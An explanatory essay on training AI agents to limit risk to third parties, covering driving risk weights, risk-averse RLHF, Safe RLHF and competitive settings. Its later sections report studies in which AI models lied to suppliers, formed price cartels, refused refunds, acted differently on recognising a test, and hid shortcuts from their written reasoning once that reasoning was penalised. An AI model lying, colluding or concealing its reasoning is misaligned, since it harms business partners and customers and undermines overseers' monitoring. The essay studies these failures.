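The advantage of ethical mode also depended on the training method, so including everyone's risk in the objective does not guarantee that the agent will learn to reduce it. Li and Okhrin tested two simpler versions of their agent, one without memory of earlier observations and one without extra practice on rare, risky moments. In five of six comparisons, these agents put others at slightly more risk in ethical mode than in selfish mode. The risk cost was close to zero most of the time, so without the extra practice the agent had little to learn from.

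### Parties, estimates and weights

All these methods need a list of the people whose outcomes count, and they ignore harm to anyone left off it, just as a reward ignores a harm it omits. A list of people is often easier to write than a list of harms. A designer who includes the residents of a street need not think of damage to their gardens, as long as the estimates of the residents' outcomes reflect it. Even so, Tolksdorf and colleagues leave out collisions between other road users, so their method would not count the harm if the car's maneuver made two other drivers swerve into each other. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want to include waterways and the climate, which would require someone to decide what counts as a good outcome for a river.

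The agent must also estimate what happens to each party. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not solve this problem. They warn that an agent with wrong estimates may rate its actions as helpful to people when they are not.

To apply a rule about individual risks, the agent needs only each person's probability of harm. To apply a risk measure to the total, it must also know how likely those harms are to occur together, because A and B differ only in that respect. Accident records can reveal a steady rate of separate injuries fairly quickly, but they may contain no trace of a shared software fault until it causes an accident.

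Finally, the designer has to choose weights. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine them, and different people's rewards have no natural common scale. If the garden owner had reported a loss of 200 per trespass instead of 20, the agent would have built the fence even with a coefficient of 1, so people could gain by exaggerating. Giving everyone's outcomes the same range would prevent this, but then one person's bruise could count as much as another's death, if each were the worst that could happen to that person. Separate budgets for each party avoid a direct comparison, but somebody still has to set them.

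Public rules settle a few of these questions. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the German ethics commission on automated driving decided in 2017 that accident algorithms must not depend on personal attributes and that human life takes priority over property. The same paper concludes that no single ethical system for automated vehicles is universally accepted. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights. In a later book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Paulo likewise argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save. Leaving the choice to buyers would be risky, since many people already pay for heavier vehicles that shift danger onto others.

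Averaging can change how much weight each person's safety gets. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the risk cost does not grow with traffic. Suppose a cyclist faces a 2% risk and nobody else faces any. With two road users in the scene, the average risk is 1% and the average difference in risk between road users is 2%. With twenty, they are 0.1% and 0.2%. Overtaking saves the same amount of time in both scenes, so in these two terms the cyclist's safety counts a tenth as much on the busier street.

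## Language models trained on reward and cost signals

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many AI agents, act by writing text, but developers often train them with the same kind of reward they use for robots. The reward may come from a user's rating, a sale or a finished task, and the harm may fall on somebody else. If a user gives top marks to a job application with an invented work history, the employer who relies on it has no say in the rating. Caution about low ratings would give the model no reason to leave out the invented history.

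### Training on the worst outputs

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains the model on examples of good text. People then compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each output y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), with

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)).

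An output that scores 1 higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL,

where KL is the relative entropy between the model and its earlier version, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to that version. The objective is risk-neutral about the score, since many good outputs can make up for a terrible one.

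*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) replaced the average with CVaR. In each round, the language model writes a batch of texts and the reward model scores them. At first the language model learns from the whole batch. The method then drops more and more of the highest-scoring texts until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. With α = 0.2 and a batch of 100, the language model ends up learning from the 20 lowest-scoring texts. The gradual start follows Greenberg and colleagues' method in the guarded maze.

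They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. In two tasks, the model had to continue a text from its opening, which was sometimes abusive, with as little toxicity as possible. In the third, it had to continue a film review as positively as possible. The table gives average scores on the most difficult prompts, and higher is better.

| Model | Non-toxicity, Jigsaw comments | Non-toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Positive sentiment, film reviews |
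|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 | −2.61 |
| With ordinary RLHF | 1.69 | 2.56 | −1.16 |
| With risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 | −0.44 |

The toxicity results are fairly convincing. Each trained model's score is an average over three training runs, and the gains of 0.37 and 0.27 are several times the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is larger but much noisier. All the scores are on a classifier's scale, so they don't measure what share of the outputs was toxic. The extra caution made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, and stricter settings of α made it worse still. A single run with the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters) also improved the film reviews, but both models are tiny by current standards.

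Risk aversion reduced toxicity here because the reward already measured toxicity. Abusive continuations scored low, so they were among the worst outputs, which were the ones the model learned from. The harm was to readers, but the low scores also made it a loss of reward for the model.

The film reviews are an example of a harm that the reward leaves out. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and went on to praise the film. Under the reward, this is a success because the worst prompt now ends positively. Somebody deciding whether to buy a ticket would be worse off, but the reward measured only how positive the text was, not whether it agreed with the reviewer's opinion. The more cautious the training was about low scores, the harder it pushed the model to reverse the most negative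 reviews.

### A separate model for harm

A helpful answer can be harmful, as when a model gives clear instructions for a burglary. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of answers that people labeled separately for helpfulness and safety, found no significant correlation between its helpfulness model's scores and the safety labels. So caution about such a helpfulness score would give little protection against unsafe answers.

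*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, applies the cost channel to language models. It trains a reward model R on people's judgments of which answer is more helpful and a cost model C on their judgments of which is more harmful. The language model then maximizes the average of R while keeping the average of C below a limit d. Training uses the Lagrangian method with a multiplier λ, and the combined score of an answer is

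(R − λC) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 0, all the weight is on helpfulness. At λ = 1, helpfulness and harm have equal weight, and at λ = 9, harm has 90% of the weight. The method splits the penalty for drifting from the earlier model equally between reward and cost, so the penalty is equally strong at every λ.

Chaudhary and colleagues object that a limit on average cost lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. Suppose the cost model gives every harmless answer −1 and a seriously harmful one 10. With a limit of 0, one answer in eleven could be seriously harmful. This could not happen with the courier's injuries, because a trip without an injury has a cost of 0 and so cannot offset one with an injury. They also point out that Safe RLHF needs two learned models, while their own method needs one. One model is enough only if its score already covers the harm.

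Several successors change how the limit works. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which answers the objection about averages. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the learned multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that handle both images and text.

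The cost labels cover harm to others as well as to the user. The 14 harm categories in BeaverTails include self-harm, where the victim may be the user, along with theft, privacy violations and animal abuse. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) supplies later preference data for training reward and cost models.

However, the cost model, written C(x, y), takes only the prompt x and the answer y as inputs, so identical answers to the same prompt must get the same cost, whatever happens afterward. Suppose a user asks for an email telling a supplier that a competitor charges $1.00 per can. The text could be the same whether or not the claim is true. If the price is invented, the supplier loses money, but the cost assigned to the email doesn't change. A designer could bring this harm into the cost channel by adding the user's invoices to the model's inputs, but would first have to anticipate the harm.

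### Sales, votes and engagement

Commercial rewards can make the omission worse, because some harmful text receives a higher reward. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings, and measured how the training affected the models' success and several kinds of undesirable content.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
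| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These patterns appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Putting an instruction in the prompt does not add it to the reward, so training can still reinforce winning text that violates the instruction.

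In these settings, the agent often harms the same people who supply its reward. A buyer who believes a false claim buys the product, and the sale counts as a success. Asking the buyer for a rating would not help unless the buyer had already discovered the deception.

A rise of 188.6% means nearly three times as much disinformation, but that could still be a small share of posts if there was little to begin with. Populist rhetoric is also not a harm in the same way as a false claim about a product. The audiences were simulated, so real buyers might have been harder or easier to fool.

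### Agents told to maximize a balance

The company Andon Labs tests how language models behave when they run a business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced its simulated vending machine and found that every model had some runs in which it stopped managing the business properly, for instance because it forgot orders. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs tells the models to maximize that balance but doesn't train them on it, so their behavior also reflects whatever their developers trained into them.

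The score leaves out losses to suppliers, customers and rivals, except where those losses affect the machine's own balance. Early in 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

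Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares newer models. It reports balances from vending machines running alone, and cartels that formed in a separate arena where models compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
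| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

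The model with the highest balance never lied, so honesty evidently need not reduce earnings much. In the earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned much less than its predecessor. Most of that gap probably comes from poor business sense rather than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor did and often left its machine mostly empty, and telling the truth doesn't require either of these. Neither comparison isolates honesty, because the models differ in many other ways.

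A model's knowledge of the test also complicates the results. Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund, reasoning that customers were only part of the simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that it lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily misconduct could be detected, not on how much harm it does. If so, the model resembles the courier that avoids only the injuries its camera records.

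Its successor Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

In December, Andon Labs moved to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three current models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Astra protected its balance mainly by doing less, and because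 it made no sales, it had no customers to cheat. The rules also protected other people directly by banning unsolicited messages and requiring easy refunds.

None of these experiments compared an agent with a version trained to be risk-averse about its sales or balance. Such training could increase or reduce harm to others. Suppose a vending agent has promised to withdraw some suspect snacks. If it keeps the promise and orders replacements, there is a 90% chance that they arrive in time and earn $100. Otherwise it earns nothing. Selling the suspect snacks earns $80 for certain. An agent that maximizes its average balance orders replacements, for an expected $90. An agent that maximizes CVaR at 10%, the average over its worst 10% of outcomes, sells the suspect snacks despite the risk to customers, because its CVaR is $80 that way and $0 with replacements.

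If each customer's illness lowered the agent's return enough, the same caution would make it order replacements, just as the cautious courier leaves the footpath when collisions damage the robot.

### Penalizing what a model writes down

A designer could change the vending agent's objective to penalize lying, but something has to detect the lies. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. That reasoning is useful evidence as long as nobody penalizes the model for what it writes there.

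An accident at Google shows how such a penalty can fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%, according to the accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

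The run was small and not part of any production model, but mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A cost channel penalizes what it detects, and here it detected mentions of a shortcut rather than use of it. The penalty also damaged the evidence a designer would have used to find the problem.

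### Whose attitude to risk should an agent adopt?

An agent has to decide how much risk to take on a user's behalf. On one view, it is the user's representative and should copy the user's attitude to risk, as a financial adviser would with a client's savings. On another, it is a product, and its developer should keep its attitude to risk within fixed limits whoever is using it. When the user bears all the losses, the main argument for copying the user's attitude is that people are entitled to take chances with their own money, while the main argument for limits is that some choices are reckless even then.

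The case for copying the user's attitude to risk is much weaker when other people bear the loss. They have not agreed to the risk, and how the user feels about losing money has no bearing on how much other people's injuries matter. A limit on recklessness does not solve the problem, because a cautious user can be as dangerous to others as a bold one. If the vending machine's owner can't afford a month without income, an agent that copies the owner's caution sells the suspect snacks, whereas an agent for a bolder owner orders replacements.

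It is better to apply the user's attitude to risk only to the user's own gains and losses, and to set a separate limit on harm to everyone else. An agent can learn about that attitude from the user's past decisions and from how the user describes it. Both are better evidence than choices between hypothetical lotteries, though they may support only a rough classification. The agent usually has no such evidence about a supplier's employees or the next person to buy a snack, so the limit on harm to them has to be set by the developer, by law, or through a process in which the people at risk have a say.

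One objection is that this takes away decisions the law leaves to users. People are allowed to drive on icy roads or hire an aggressive negotiator, though both can hurt others. Users who find an agent too careful may also switch to a competitor's, so a developer that tries to protect outsiders could lose business without protecting anybody. These are good reasons to set the main limits by law, which binds every developer.

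But a developer can give an agent's setting to millions of users at once, so it differs somewhat from one person's choice. If a million agents each take a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody, they injure ten people on average, although hardly any user would see an injury. If a user neither foresaw the harm nor knew about the setting, it may be unclear who is responsible, so developers and users have reason to agree on that before the agent starts work.
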